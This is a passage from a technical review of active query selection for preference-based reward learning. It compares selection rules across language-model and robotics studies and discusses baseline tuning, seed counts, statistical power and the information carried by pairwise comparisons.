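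Even the larger leads on the reward benchmark might not produce a better policy. Adding the starting score of 0.290 puts every method except DeltaQwen between 0.51 and 0.63. These scores fall within the range where Malik and colleagues, using the same 8-billion-parameter model as the policy, found no clear difference after PPO.

Most of the policy gains come from AlpacaEval 2. A win rate can rise while general ability falls, as in some of Oh and colleagues' runs, but that did not happen here. The average gain on the other three tests was +0.036 for random sampling, +0.083 for DRTS and +0.067 for DeltaUCB.

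### Why the best answers made poor pairs

Double Thompson sampling, which needed a tenth as many labels as random sampling in Dwaracherla and colleagues' study, did worse than random sampling on both measures here. Their test required the reward model to distinguish good answers from slightly better ones. DPO instead raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. If the judge scores the two answers 4.9 and 4.6, the model learns little from the pair, and the label is more likely to be wrong. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a reward model can pick a correct answer from among incorrect ones, and comparisons between two excellent answers don't teach that either.

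InfoMax failed for a different reason. It chose small models disproportionately often because the quality of their answers is erratic, while the ensemble has little uncertainty about large models, whose answers are almost always good. The preferred answers in InfoMax's comparisons scored 3.7 on average, barely above the answers that lost under random sampling.

Pairs with a large gap avoid both problems, because the preferred answer is good and the judge can easily tell which one it is. The gap also seems to matter more than the uncertainty estimates. MaxMin came close to DRTS on both measures without using such estimates, and InfoMax, which relies on them entirely, did not beat random sampling on either measure. DRTS and DeltaUCB contribute a way to find large-gap pairs with two judged answers per prompt, instead of the 30 that MaxMin needs. The frozen reward model under their ensemble already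 scores about as well as the judge on RewardBench 2. Nobody tested whether that model could have found the gaps by itself, without new labels.

Large gaps also require a varied pool. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted DRTS to the 15 largest models, its gain on the policy tests fell from +0.112 to +0.017. With the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was +0.090. The gaps are much smaller when active selection is among a single policy's own answers, as in Oh and colleagues' study.

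DeltaQwen's pairs also have a large gap, but they always come from the same two models. A policy can learn from them to write more like the larger model, but a reward model may learn only to tell the two apart, which helps little with answers from other models. The team attributes the reward model's poor performance to this lack of variety.

Reward model accuracy and policy quality also diverged when the team compared possible judges in early experiments. A Skywork reward model scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, well above the judge's 0.744, but policies trained on the Skywork model's labels were significantly worse.

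### Other training algorithms

The advantage of active selection shrank when either of two related algorithms, IPO or SimPO, replaced DPO. IPO maximises the win rate against a fixed policy, and SimPO adjusts an answer's score for its length. The table gives the average gain on the four policy tests.

| Method | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | +0.046 | +0.123 | +0.166 |
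| Double Thompson sampling | +0.023 | +0.128 | +0.103 |
| InfoMax | +0.016 | −0.264 | +0.013 |
| DeltaQwen | +0.137 | +0.098 | +0.145 |
| DRTS | +0.127 | +0.158 | +0.181 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.120 | +0.126 | +0.175 |

On the full data set, DRTS led random sampling by 0.081 with DPO, 0.035 with IPO and 0.015 with SimPO. The SimPO lead equals SimPO's standard deviation between seeds, and DeltaUCB's leads with IPO and SimPO are even smaller. The active methods had a clearer advantage with fewer pairs, because random sampling caught up only late.

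Changing the algorithm from DPO to SimPO raised random sampling's gain by 0.120, more than any selection method added under DPO. With IPO, training on InfoMax's pairs reduced the policy's accuracy on the mathematics test from 75.8% to 0.1%, although a reward model trained on InfoMax pairs had looked slightly better than one trained on random pairs.

Changing the prompt collection mattered less. On three other collections of 80,000 to 272,000 prompts, DRTS and DeltaUCB scored 0.047 to 0.068 higher than random sampling on the policy tests with DPO. On the reward benchmark, their difference from random sampling ranged from −0.012 to +0.040.

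### Choosing queries for the policy in robotics

A selection rule can also choose queries to improve the policy directly, as Myers and colleagues' car did when it asked only questions likely to improve its next action. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The robot has time for only four steps, and two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A rule that tries to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four foods.

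Their method first draws several reward functions from the posterior and computes a good policy for each. It then chooses a query in two steps:

1. Find the two candidate policies, π₁ and π₂, for which the difference in total reward, G(π₁) − G(π₂), is most uncertain.
2. Choose the query whose answer gives the most information about that difference.

Suppose the robot's reward estimates for the cherry, the apple and the corn are independent, with variances of 9, 1 and 1. A rule that reduces uncertainty about the reward would select a query about the cherry. Both routes collect the cherry, so the answer leaves the variance of the difference in reward between them at 2. An exact rating of the apple would cut that variance to 1.

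The clearest test used two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. Each method chose 20 clips from recordings of one fixed exploration policy, and a simulated expert rated each clip numerically. The table shows regret, which is how much less true reward a policy earned than one trained on the true reward, so lower is better.

| Selection method | Swimmer | Ant |
| --- | --- | --- |
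| Random sampling | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Lindner and colleagues' method | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, with candidate policies updated only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Standard errors were about 1 or less over 30 seeds. The new method's reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall, but its policies were far better. Ordinary information gain spread its queries over the whole corridor and did slightly worse than random sampling. All the methods chose from the same recordings, so the difference comes from the selection rule. The new method took about 40 hours of computing time per run, compared with two or three for the others.

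The advantage was smaller with comparisons. In a driving simulator with a simple reward, the method only slightly outperformed information gain. Lindner and colleagues also tested it with a neural reward model on eight standard robot tasks, using 1,400 simulated comparisons and five seeds per task. On average it learned faster than random sampling, with a clear gain on Hopper, a one-legged robot. It did about as well as random sampling on Walker and worse on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. In these runs it could also query clips from its candidate policies, which the baselines did not have. Removing those clips usually hurt its performance but helped on one task, so the extra clips explain part of the difference.

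Queries selected for the policy cover only what distinguishes the candidate policies in one environment. Lindner and colleagues warn that the resulting reward model may not generalise well to other environments, which is a drawback if it will be reused.

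## Audits of baselines, tuning and random variation

An active method can beat random sampling largely because of how researchers ran the experiment, rather than because it chose better queries. Several teams have rerun comparisons to see how often this happens, mostly in image and tabular classification, where runs take little enough compute to repeat many times. Preference learning experiments have the same weaknesses.

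### Random sampling with better training

Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, found two papers that had trained on a random 20% of CIFAR-10 under identical settings but reported accuracies 13 points apart. That difference is much larger than the gains most papers claim for active selection.

They tuned the learning rate and other training settings, then added two kinds of regularization to stop the network from memorising its few labelled images. One randomly distorts the images, and the other averages the network's parameters over several points in training. The table compares their random-sampling baselines with published CIFAR-10 results for core-set selection and for VAAL, which selects images unlike the labelled ones.

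| Share labelled | VAAL, as published | Core-set, as published | Random, tuned | Random, tuned and regularized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 61.4% | 60% | 69.5% | 79.9% |
| 20% | 68.2% | 68% | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| 40% | 76.0% | 74% | 82.6% | 89.7% |

At 10% of the labels, every method has only its random starting set, so the differences in that row come from training and other details of the set-up, not from selection. Regularization alone added about 10 points there and about 10 on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 26.6% to 36.7%. On CIFAR-10, regularized training on 20% of the labels beat unregularized training on 40%.

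Better training also improves active methods, so Munjal and colleagues reran them under the same conditions. They trained 25 networks per method, five on each of five random starting sets. No active method differed significantly from random sampling, and the standard deviation between runs was 1 to 2.5 points. With regularization, the results varied less and the methods became almost indistinguishable.

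The choice of optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters, also affected whether active selection beat random sampling. With one common optimizer, VAAL beat random sampling by 1.6 points at 20% of the labels and 2.3 points at 30%. With another, random sampling was slightly ahead at both percentages, and its accuracy at 20% was 80.1%, up from 74.1% with the first optimizer. Poor training therefore tends to favour active selection, probably because a badly trained network has more to gain from well-chosen examples.

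Regularization also helped when some labels were wrong, which matters for preference data. When Munjal and colleagues shuffled 20% of the newly collected labels, the unregularized network finished at about 70% accuracy and the regularized one at about 85%. Both networks were trained on randomly chosen images. A preference-learning study with a poorly regularized reward model could therefore overstate how much label noise hurts its random-sampling baseline.

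Their evidence has gaps. On ImageNet, both active methods they tested finished about 0.4 points ahead of random sampling with regularization, but they could run each method only once. On the CIFAR data sets, they added at least 2,500 labels at a time, so the result may not hold for small batches.

### Labels that the budget leaves out

Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, describe a "validation paradox". To compare selection methods or settings on a new task, a developer would have to collect a separate set of labels for each option, which would use up the labels that active selection is supposed to save. Developers therefore have to choose the method in advance, based on its record on other tasks.

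Published experiments often tune methods on labels they don't count towards the budget, because the labels already exist and the experimenters can try as many settings as they like. This favours the active method, which usually has more settings to adjust than random sampling. In preference learning, BAL-PM was tuned this way, on a separate validation set. *Does Deep Active Learning Work in the Wild?* also objects to tuning a method by rerunning it. It tests eleven active methods on eight problems while varying the pool ratio, the number of candidates per selected query.

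Labels used by both arms can also distort the result. Lüth and colleagues tuned the learning rate, weight decay and data augmentation once, before selection began, on a validation set five times the size of the starting set. Their smallest CIFAR-10 runs used 50 starting labels and 250 validation labels. Counting the validation labels for both arms lowers the percentage saved, just as counting a random first batch does.

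Tuning nevertheless helped a lot. Their network reached about 44% accuracy with 200 labels, whereas a network in an earlier study had needed 1,000. Their random-sampling baseline also beat the published results of several recent active methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Active selection still did better in this audit than in the one by Munjal and colleagues. BADGE matched or beat random sampling in every setting, and the gains were larger on data sets with very unequal class sizes. Lüth and colleagues had held out two of these, one of skin lesions and one of traffic images, while developing their set-up. On the traffic images, entropy sampling and BALD each did worse than random sampling under one kind of training. This could not have been predicted from the development data, so a result on a familiar benchmark is little evidence of the risk on a new task. However, the study used only three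 seeds, and pretraining reduced the gain from active selection.

Choosing when to stop training also uses labels. An experimenter who checks ten saved versions of a model on the test set and reports the best one will overstate its quality. If chance variation in the scores is independent and has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points too high on average. If the other arm's scores have a standard deviation of half a point, its best version will be about 0.8 points too high. The comparison therefore favours an arm with noisier scores or more saved versions.

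In actual use, the developer has no test set. Kottke, Schellinger and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Assessing Active Learning Performance at Runtime*, point out that the developer gets one attempt and can't reliably measure performance along the way. The labels collected by the active method are a poor substitute for a test set, because the method chose them for being unusual or difficult. A developer who wants a trustworthy estimate also needs some randomly chosen labels, which should count toward the labeling budget.

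### Seeds, hardware and luck

*Randomness is the Root of All Evil* (Ji, Kaestner and colleagues, 2023) compared seven active methods and random sampling on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, varying one source of randomness at a time. The starting images, the network's initial parameters and the batch size all changed how the methods ranked. BALD ranked first with batches of 1,000 images, but entropy sampling beat it with batches of 2,000 and 4,000.

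The ranking of methods changed even with the model of graphics card. BADGE scored slightly above BALD on one card and well below it on another, although the seeds were the same and the software was set to give repeatable results. Random sampling scored worst on the first card, so the changes in ranking were mainly among methods that beat it.

Some of the changes may come from the test Ji and colleagues used. They compared methods using three trials each at a 90% confidence level, at which two equally good methods will appear different about one time in ten. Their more useful finding is that the ranking of active methods with similar performance rarely stays the same when the set-up changes.

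*Towards Comparable Active Learning* traces part of the problem to software that uses a single seed for everything. If one selection method draws an extra random number, every later draw changes, including those that split the data or set the network's initial parameters, so two methods run with the same seed can start from different conditions. The benchmark avoids this by giving the selection method, the data and the network separate random number generators.

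The same paper estimates how many runs a comparison needs. It drew subsets of different sizes from 50 runs on Splice, a tabular data set, and compared their typical scores. The scores varied widely among subsets of fewer than ten runs, and the outliers disappeared only at 42 or more. That threshold is probably too high as a general rule, because any two sets of 42 runs drawn from the same 50 share at least 34 and are bound to agree.

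*A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning* compared 100 runs of margin sampling on the same data set and found that even groups of three or five runs sometimes put the method below random sampling. Repeating the full benchmark with three randomly drawn runs per experiment also changed the final ranking of the methods.

### How large a gap five seeds can detect

Suppose the results of both methods vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, and each method gets n runs. The standard t-test at the 5% level calls a gap significant if it exceeds about

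t · SD · √(2/n)

where t depends on n and is 2.31 for five runs per method. That gives 2.31 × 1 × 0.63, or about 1.5 points. A true gap of 1.5 points is still not enough for a reliable experiment, because chance will push the measured gap below the threshold about half the time. To find the gap four times in five, the true difference has to be about 2 points.

| Runs per method | Measured gap needed for significance | True gap found four times in five |
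| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.3 points | 3.1 points |
| 5 | 1.5 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |
| 20 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 50 | 0.4 points | 0.6 points |

The smallest detectable gap scales with the standard deviation. At a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the upper end of what Munjal and colleagues measured, five runs are enough to reliably detect only a true gap of about 5 points or more.

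Using too few seeds causes two kinds of error, although it doesn't favour either arm in a single planned comparison. First, real gains often go undetected. If the true gap is one point, five runs per method will detect it less than three times in ten, and when they do, the measured gap will usually be too large. Second, a paper that tries many methods will probably find an apparent winner by luck. If eight active methods are exactly as good as random sampling and each gets five runs, the best of them will still lead random sampling by about 0.6 points on average.

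Using the same starting labels and initial parameters for both arms cancels out some of the random variation. If the paired runs have a correlation of 0.5, the gap that can be detected 80% of the time with five runs falls from about 2.0 points to 1.7.

If scores vary across runs with a standard deviation of one point, an experiment would need 64 runs per method to reliably detect a half-point gap. Most claims of large savings on the flat part of a learning curve therefore rest on gaps too small to distinguish from chance in those experiments.

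### Settings that change the ranking

Gonsior and colleagues ran the largest of these audits to find out why benchmarks contradict each other. They combined 92 data sets, five ways of splitting each into training and test data, 20 starting sets, 28 implementations of selection methods, six batch sizes and three kinds of classifier. The resulting 4,636,800 combinations took about 3.6 million processor hours to run.

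Gonsior and colleagues found that the data set had the largest effect on the results. The batch size, the classifier and the way of condensing a learning curve into one number also changed the ranking of methods. For example, an average over the first five rounds can rank methods differently from the final score. The test split and the starting set hardly mattered. This seems to contradict Ji and colleagues, but Gonsior and colleagues averaged over many data sets and settings, so luck with any one starting set largely cancelled out. They stress that the result holds only for a large and varied set of experiments.

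The software implementation sometimes mattered more than the method. Two versions of the QUIRE method, from different software packages, gave results with a correlation of only 44.5%. Two versions of random sampling had a correlation of 78.5%, which roughly indicates how much disagreement chance alone can produce. QUIRE's two versions disagreed far more, so at least one probably differs from the published method in ways that affect its results.

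In the overall ranking, only the margin-based methods beat random sampling, and most differences on individual data sets were below one point. Gonsior and colleagues cut off any method that took more than five minutes per round and scored missing results as zero, so the ranking penalises slow methods. They chose five minutes because annotators would probably wait about as long as a coffee break.

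Random samples of around 4,000 combinations nearly always gave a ranking close to that from the full grid, so there is no need to repeat the whole grid. Samples of fewer than 2,000 often gave a different ranking. Most preference-learning studies test a few dozen combinations at most, so one study's ranking of selection methods should be treated as provisional.

### Pools, judges and computing costs

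Classification audits miss some of the problems that can arise in preference learning, where the system may generate its own candidates and an AI judge may score the result.

When the active method and the baseline choose from different pools, the comparison is biased toward the one with the better pool. If the active method chooses from newer or more varied answers, as in *EnQuery*, its results reflect those answers as well as its choices. Restricting the pool can make an active method look worse. When Ji and colleagues let methods choose from only a random subset of the unlabelled images on CIFAR-10, BALD and BADGE did worse than with the full pool.

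When the same judge supplies the labels and scores the policy, the evaluation favours active selection, which is designed to learn quickly from that judge. AERO's weaker result on a benchmark with a separate judge is consistent with this bias.

Leaving out computing costs always favours active selection, and the omission matters most when an AI judge supplies cheap labels.

### How the preference studies measure up

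The table applies the seed calculation to some of the main comparisons. The third column gives the true gap, in standard deviations between runs, that each study would have an 80% chance of detecting if its analysis treated the two arms as independent.

| Study | Runs per method | Gap found reliably | Spread, tuning and computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Christiano and colleagues, games | 3 | 3.1 | Gains appear as curves, with no average |
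| Lee and colleagues | 10 | 1.3 | Score leaves out the best and worst quarters of runs |
| Lindner and colleagues, corridor | 30 | 0.7 | Standard errors; 40 hours per run, against two or three |
| Gleave and Irving | 5 | 2.0 | 95% intervals |
| Melo and colleagues | 5 | 2.0 | Active method tuned on extra labels; computing time given |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | 5 | 2.0 | Active arm generated five times as much text |
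| Muldrew and colleagues | 9 | 1.4 | Same judge for labels and scores |
| Zhao and Jun, chatbot answers | 50 | 0.6 | Confidence intervals |
| Singhal and colleagues | 3 | 3.1 | One run for the largest model |
| Oh and colleagues | 3 | 3.1 | Standard deviations; 181 seconds per cycle, against 9 |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 5 | 2.0 | Standard deviations; active methods tuned separately for each measure |

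Null results from three to five runs are weak evidence that active selection has no effect. Gleave and Irving could have missed a modest gain, and so could Oh and colleagues in any single comparison. Oh and colleagues tested 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, which partly makes up for the few seeds, and random sampling led in 17 of them. If the two methods were equally good and the combinations independent, random sampling would lead in 17 or more about one time in eight. The results therefore rule out a large, consistent advantage for active selection, but they don't show that random sampling is better.

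Training active selection and random sampling with the same procedure is fair, but it doesn't show that the procedure is good. Melikidze and colleagues come closest to the kind of test that Munjal and colleagues ran. Most of active selection's lead disappeared when they replaced DPO with SimPO. Many language-model studies train only with DPO, so part of their reported gain may depend on that choice.

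Seed variation alone is unlikely to explain some of the larger savings, such as the tenfold reduction in labels that Dwaracherla and colleagues report, although there are doubts about their simulated judge.

### What a fair comparison reports

A reader can judge a claimed label saving only if the study gives the following:

- The score of every run, with at least ten runs per method and more if the claimed gap is smaller than the variation between runs. Both arms should share their starting labels and initial parameters.
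- An interval for the label saving as well as for the gap in performance.
- The effort spent on tuning each arm, and results for random sampling under more than one training algorithm.
- Every label used, including those for warm-up, calibration, validation and any existing reward model that helped choose the queries.
- The source, age and size of the candidate pool, with a random arm that draws from exactly the same candidates.
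- A label budget and a rule for choosing the final model, both fixed in advance. *Towards Comparable Active Learning* ends each experiment when a method reaches 99% of the accuracy that the full data set gives, or when the best method gained less than 2% over the last fifth of the rounds.
- Scores from people or a judge that didn't supply the labels, along with a test of general ability if the study trains a language model.
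- Results on at least one task that played no part in developing the method.
- Computing time and generated text per label, and the price per label above which the method saves money.

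## Why gains in robotics shrink for language models

The more candidate queries differ in usefulness, the more a selection method can gain over random sampling. If every answer would improve the reward model equally, no method can beat random sampling, however good its uncertainty estimates are. Gleave and Irving suggested this as one possible reason for their null result on Reddit summaries. Gains may therefore be smaller for language models than in robotics because the queries differ less in usefulness, or because the selection rules are worse at finding the useful ones.

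### Information in one comparison

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer determines an unknown quantity. Take a reward with a single unknown weight w, and a pair whose feature values differ by x. Raising w by a small amount δ raises the reward difference by x·δ, which under the Bradley–Terry model raises the probability p of preferring the first item by p(1 − p)·x·δ. The answer is a coin flip with variance p(1 − p). Squaring the shift per unit of δ and dividing by the variance gives

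information = p(1 − p)·x²

Liu and colleagues give the version for many weights, in which a matrix built from all the feature differences replaces x².

With one weight, x and p are tied together, because w·x = ln(p/(1 − p)). Substituting for x leaves a formula in p alone:

information = p(1 − p)·[ln(p/(1 − p))]² / w²

| Chance of the expected answer | Information, in units of 1/w² |
| --- | --- |
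| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 75% | 0.23 |
| 92% | 0.44 |
| 99% | 0.21 |
| 99.9% | 0.05 |

A query gives the most information about w when the probability of one answer is near 92%. A tie gives none, since two items can tie only if they have the same feature value, and then the answer doesn't depend on w. The delivery robot's best question was a tie because its unknown was t, the length at which the preference flips. Changing t shifts every reward difference by the same amount, so the information varies between queries only through p(1 − p), which is largest at a tie.

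The peak at 92% helps explain why choosing queries with predictions near 50% can fail, but 92% is not a general target. If the developer only needs to know whether w is positive, the most lopsided pair is the best query. With two or more weights, feature differences can also cancel. Suppose one car is 3 units faster than another but keeps 3 units less distance, and the two features matter about equally. The prediction is then about 50%, yet the answer provides a lot of information about the trade-off. A 50% prediction can therefore come from one of the best queries in the pool or from a pair of nearly identical options.

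Zhao and Jun showed the harm of confusing the two with a simulated pool of 100 pairs with 15 features. Sixty pairs had feature differences of length 1 and clear winners, and the other 40 had differences of length 0.15 and were close to ties. By the formula, a label on one of the 60 carries 35 to 40 times as much information as a label on one of the 40. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the 40 near-ties and did far worse than every other method, including random sampling, at identifying the better item in each pair.

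### Two invented pools

Suppose information adds up over labels and a reward model needs 300 units of it. Two pools each hold 10,000 pairs that carry 1 unit on average. In the uneven pool, 500 pairs carry 10 units each and the rest carry about 0.53 each. In the even pool, half the pairs carry 1.2 units each and half carry 0.8.

| Labels needed | Uneven pool | Even pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random sampling | 300 | 300 |
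| Perfect selection | 30 | 250 |
| Crude selection | 124 | 288 |

In the uneven pool, the crude rule picks one of the 500 best pairs 20% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. In the even pool, it picks a pair from the better half 60% of the time. The crude rule saves 59% of the labels in the uneven pool, while a perfect rule saves only 17% in the even pool.

Good queries also run out. If the reward model needs 6,000 units, perfect selection in the uneven pool uses up the 500 best pairs and then needs 1,900 ordinary ones, which reduces the saving from 90% to 60%.

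Pools of robot trajectories are probably more uneven than pools of language model answers. Most random trajectories in the mini-golf paper's simulations are useless, so a random pair often shows two failures with similar features. A competent language model rarely writes nonsense, so two random answers usually give a labeller something to compare.

### Thousands of unknown weights

The robot tasks with the clearest gains had three to six features. The language models that Liu and colleagues list represent a text with 768 to 12,288 numbers. In the mini-golf paper, Bıyık and colleagues state, without testing it, that flexible models such as neural networks need so many parameters that active learning becomes impractical or loses its advantage.

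One plausible reason is that there are far more weights to learn than labels. With 4,096 weights and 1,000 labels, the labels give no information about at least 3,096 independent combinations of the weights. Almost any new pair gives some information about these combinations, so the candidate pairs look similarly useful. In theory, though, more features need not reduce the saving from active selection. In an example constructed by Zhao and Jun, its advantage over spreading labels evenly grows with the number of features.

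Few experiments vary the number of features. *DAPPER* (2025), a study of teaching robots skills from preferences, raised it from two to four and six. With more features, learning tended to need more queries, and people could tell the two options apart in fewer of them. Earlier methods struggled most with six features, where people could distinguish the options in very few queries. This is evidence that more features make preference learning harder, but the experiment doesn't compare active with random selection, so it can't show whether active selection saves fewer labels as features increase.

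Two other studies compare active selection with random sampling while keeping the number of weights high. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* trained networks with more than 4,000 weights on 12 simulated control tasks, using 12 seeds and only 60 queries per task. Its method tracks uncertainty in just 200 combinations of the weights. Choosing queries by information gain matched or beat random sampling with all five uncertainty methods tested. The study also varied the number of combinations, but only to compare two ways of constructing them.

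Zhao and Jun's test on recorded human choices is the most direct one for language, because it uses a linear reward on frozen features, which resembles a robot task with far more features. The greedy rule kept its lead throughout. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, which Zhao and Jun attribute to its ignoring the answers already collected. Uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. The margins over random sampling appear only in charts, but the result suggests that thousands of unknowns are not enough on their own to remove the gain.

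### Building queries or picking them

The mini-golf program could search over every speed and angle for the most informative pair of shots, and the robot could then play them. A developer can't request an answer at a chosen position in a language model's internal representation, and can only choose from the answers the models generate.

Batch methods for simulated robots picked from 500,000 pairs generated in advance and still beat random sampling, so building queries from scratch doesn't seem essential. The variety of the pool matters more. The best evidence comes from Melikidze and colleagues, whose selection rule lost most of its gain when they kept only the larger language models in the pool. Only the pool changed, so this is stronger evidence than most comparisons between studies. But it covers only one training algorithm and one AI judge. Their rule also looked for large gaps in quality,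 so the result doesn't show how much variety an uncertainty-based rule needs.

### Models that share a pretrained base

Gleave and Irving found that ensemble disagreement correlated only weakly with error in models of 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters, though the correlation rose modestly with model size. This is good evidence that poor uncertainty estimates contributed to their null result. They suspect the estimates are poor because the ensemble members share a pretrained model, but they haven't tested this against an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. They suggest fine-tuning only a small subset of each network's parameters, so that many more members fit in memory.

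They also thought the selection rule alone was unlikely to be the cause, since disagreement had worked for Christiano and colleagues. The subspace study gives some reason to doubt that. With disagreement or entropy in place of information gain, active selection no longer kept up with random sampling for all five uncertainty methods. The study used small networks on control tasks, with no pretrained language model, so a poor match between the selection rule and the uncertainty estimate can remove the gain in robotics too.

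Better uncertainty estimates don't always widen the gap between active and random selection. In the subspace study, the new method matched or beat the four others even when its queries were random. Part of its advantage therefore came from learning more from each answer, which helps both active and random selection.

### Noisy and uneven answers

Noise limits the saving in a way that a short calculation can show. Suppose that all the pairs in a pool have feature differences of the same length, so that only p(1 − p) separates good queries from bad ones. It can't exceed 0.25. Two people who answer the same question independently agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p). If A is the average agreement over the pool, the average of p(1 − p) is (1 − A)/2. A rule that asked only about perfect ties would then save at most

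1 − [(1 − A)/2] / 0.25 = 2A − 1

of the labels that random sampling needs for the same total information. At the 60% to 75% agreement typical of text, the limit is 20% to 50%. At 95%, which a reliable simulated teacher can reach, it is 90%.

The limit applies only to the gain from avoiding predictable answers. Selection can save more if feature differences vary in length or if random sampling keeps drawing similar comparisons. In experiments with an AI judge, Shen and colleagues tested a rule that uses only the feature differences. Their D-optimal rules, which also use the predicted answers, did better, so the predictions helped.

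Noise that varies across pairs is a separate problem. Gleave and Irving argue that selecting pairs by total uncertainty works much like selecting them by epistemic uncertainty when the noise is similar across pairs. It was not similar across the pairs of Reddit summaries.

The subspace study comes closest to changing only the source of the labels. Active selection helped with generated labels but not with crowd labels, which the researchers attribute to the mix of people in the crowd. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because Zhao and Jun's labels also came from people.

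Differences between annotators could even create gains. If annotator j answers with reliability β_j, the information in an answer is multiplied by β_j², so on a close call an annotator with β = 2 gives about four times as much information as one with β = 1. Liu and colleagues describe methods that choose the annotator along with the query. Most of the language-model comparisons treat all labels as coming from one source.

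### Strong starting models and fresh answers

Oh and colleagues attribute their null result to strong pretrained models and varied, fresh answers, though they didn't test either cause separately. To support the first explanation, they cite the idea that alignment mostly changes a model's style, for which broad coverage is enough. Replacing a GPT-5-nano judge with stronger GPT-5 models didn't change the outcome, which counts against poor labels as the cause.

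A small robotics experiment shows that active selection can help less when the reward model starts out better. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* tested a simulated running robot with 25, 50 or 100 initial queries before active selection began. With 50, ensemble disagreement scored 41.6 and random sampling 34.2. The lead was smaller with 25 and with 100. The researchers argue that 25 labels are too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without active selection. A pretrained language model may start out closer to the 100-query case.

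BAL-PM still saved about a third of the labels with much larger language models, which suggests that strong pretraining alone doesn't remove the benefit of selection. But Melo and colleagues measured a reward model on recorded answers, while Oh and colleagues measured a trained policy, so a strong starting model could still reduce the benefit for policies. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* found that selection helped even among the current policy's own answers, so varied, fresh answers don't always make selection redundant.

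### Large batches and weak baselines

Batch size explains some failures in both fields. In the same offline benchmark, disagreement beat random sampling with 5, 10 and 20 queries per round, but its scores of 31.1, 41.6 and 32.5 suggest that chance played a large part. Batches of 20 are also tiny for language-model projects. Zhao and Jun wrote their greedy rule for one query at a time, but it kept its lead when they tested it in batches of 50. For BAL-PM, a diversity term was enough to make batches of 320 work. Large batches therefore seem to hurt mainly the rules that ignore overlap between queries.

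Weak baselines in the robotics studies are the least tested explanation. Nobody appears to have rerun the main comparisons with a carefully tuned random-sampling baseline, as Munjal and colleagues did for images. Doing so would probably shrink some of the gains, because a baseline that sampled evenly across clearly different trajectories, or only from recent ones, might close part of the gap without estimating uncertainty.

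Part of the gap between the fields may also come from what they measure. Many robotics studies score how close the learned reward is to the true one, and differences between methods are easier to see on that measure than in the trained policies. When the subspace study trained policies on its learned rewards, the five active methods produced similar policies, all about as good as or slightly worse than one trained on the true reward.

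### Results that don't fit the divide

The contrast between the fields has exceptions in both. In language, BAL-PM's saving comes from human labels, and the gains that *Efficient Exploration at Scale* and Melikidze and colleagues reported in 2026 are much larger. In robotics, RENEW did no better than its random baseline on a maze task, LEMUR's gain from entropy selection was small, and Lindner and colleagues' method did worse than random sampling on HalfCheetah.

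Uneven candidates can explain many of these results. Melikidze and colleagues used language models of very unequal quality, the Reddit pool repeats its posts, and in the sentiment example from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* most random pairs would be near-copies. It is less clear whether unevenness explains the results of RENEW or of *ActiveDPO*, which reports gains from only three answers per prompt, all written by a single policy. None of these studies measured how informative its candidate queries were, so this explanation is inferred from their set-ups.
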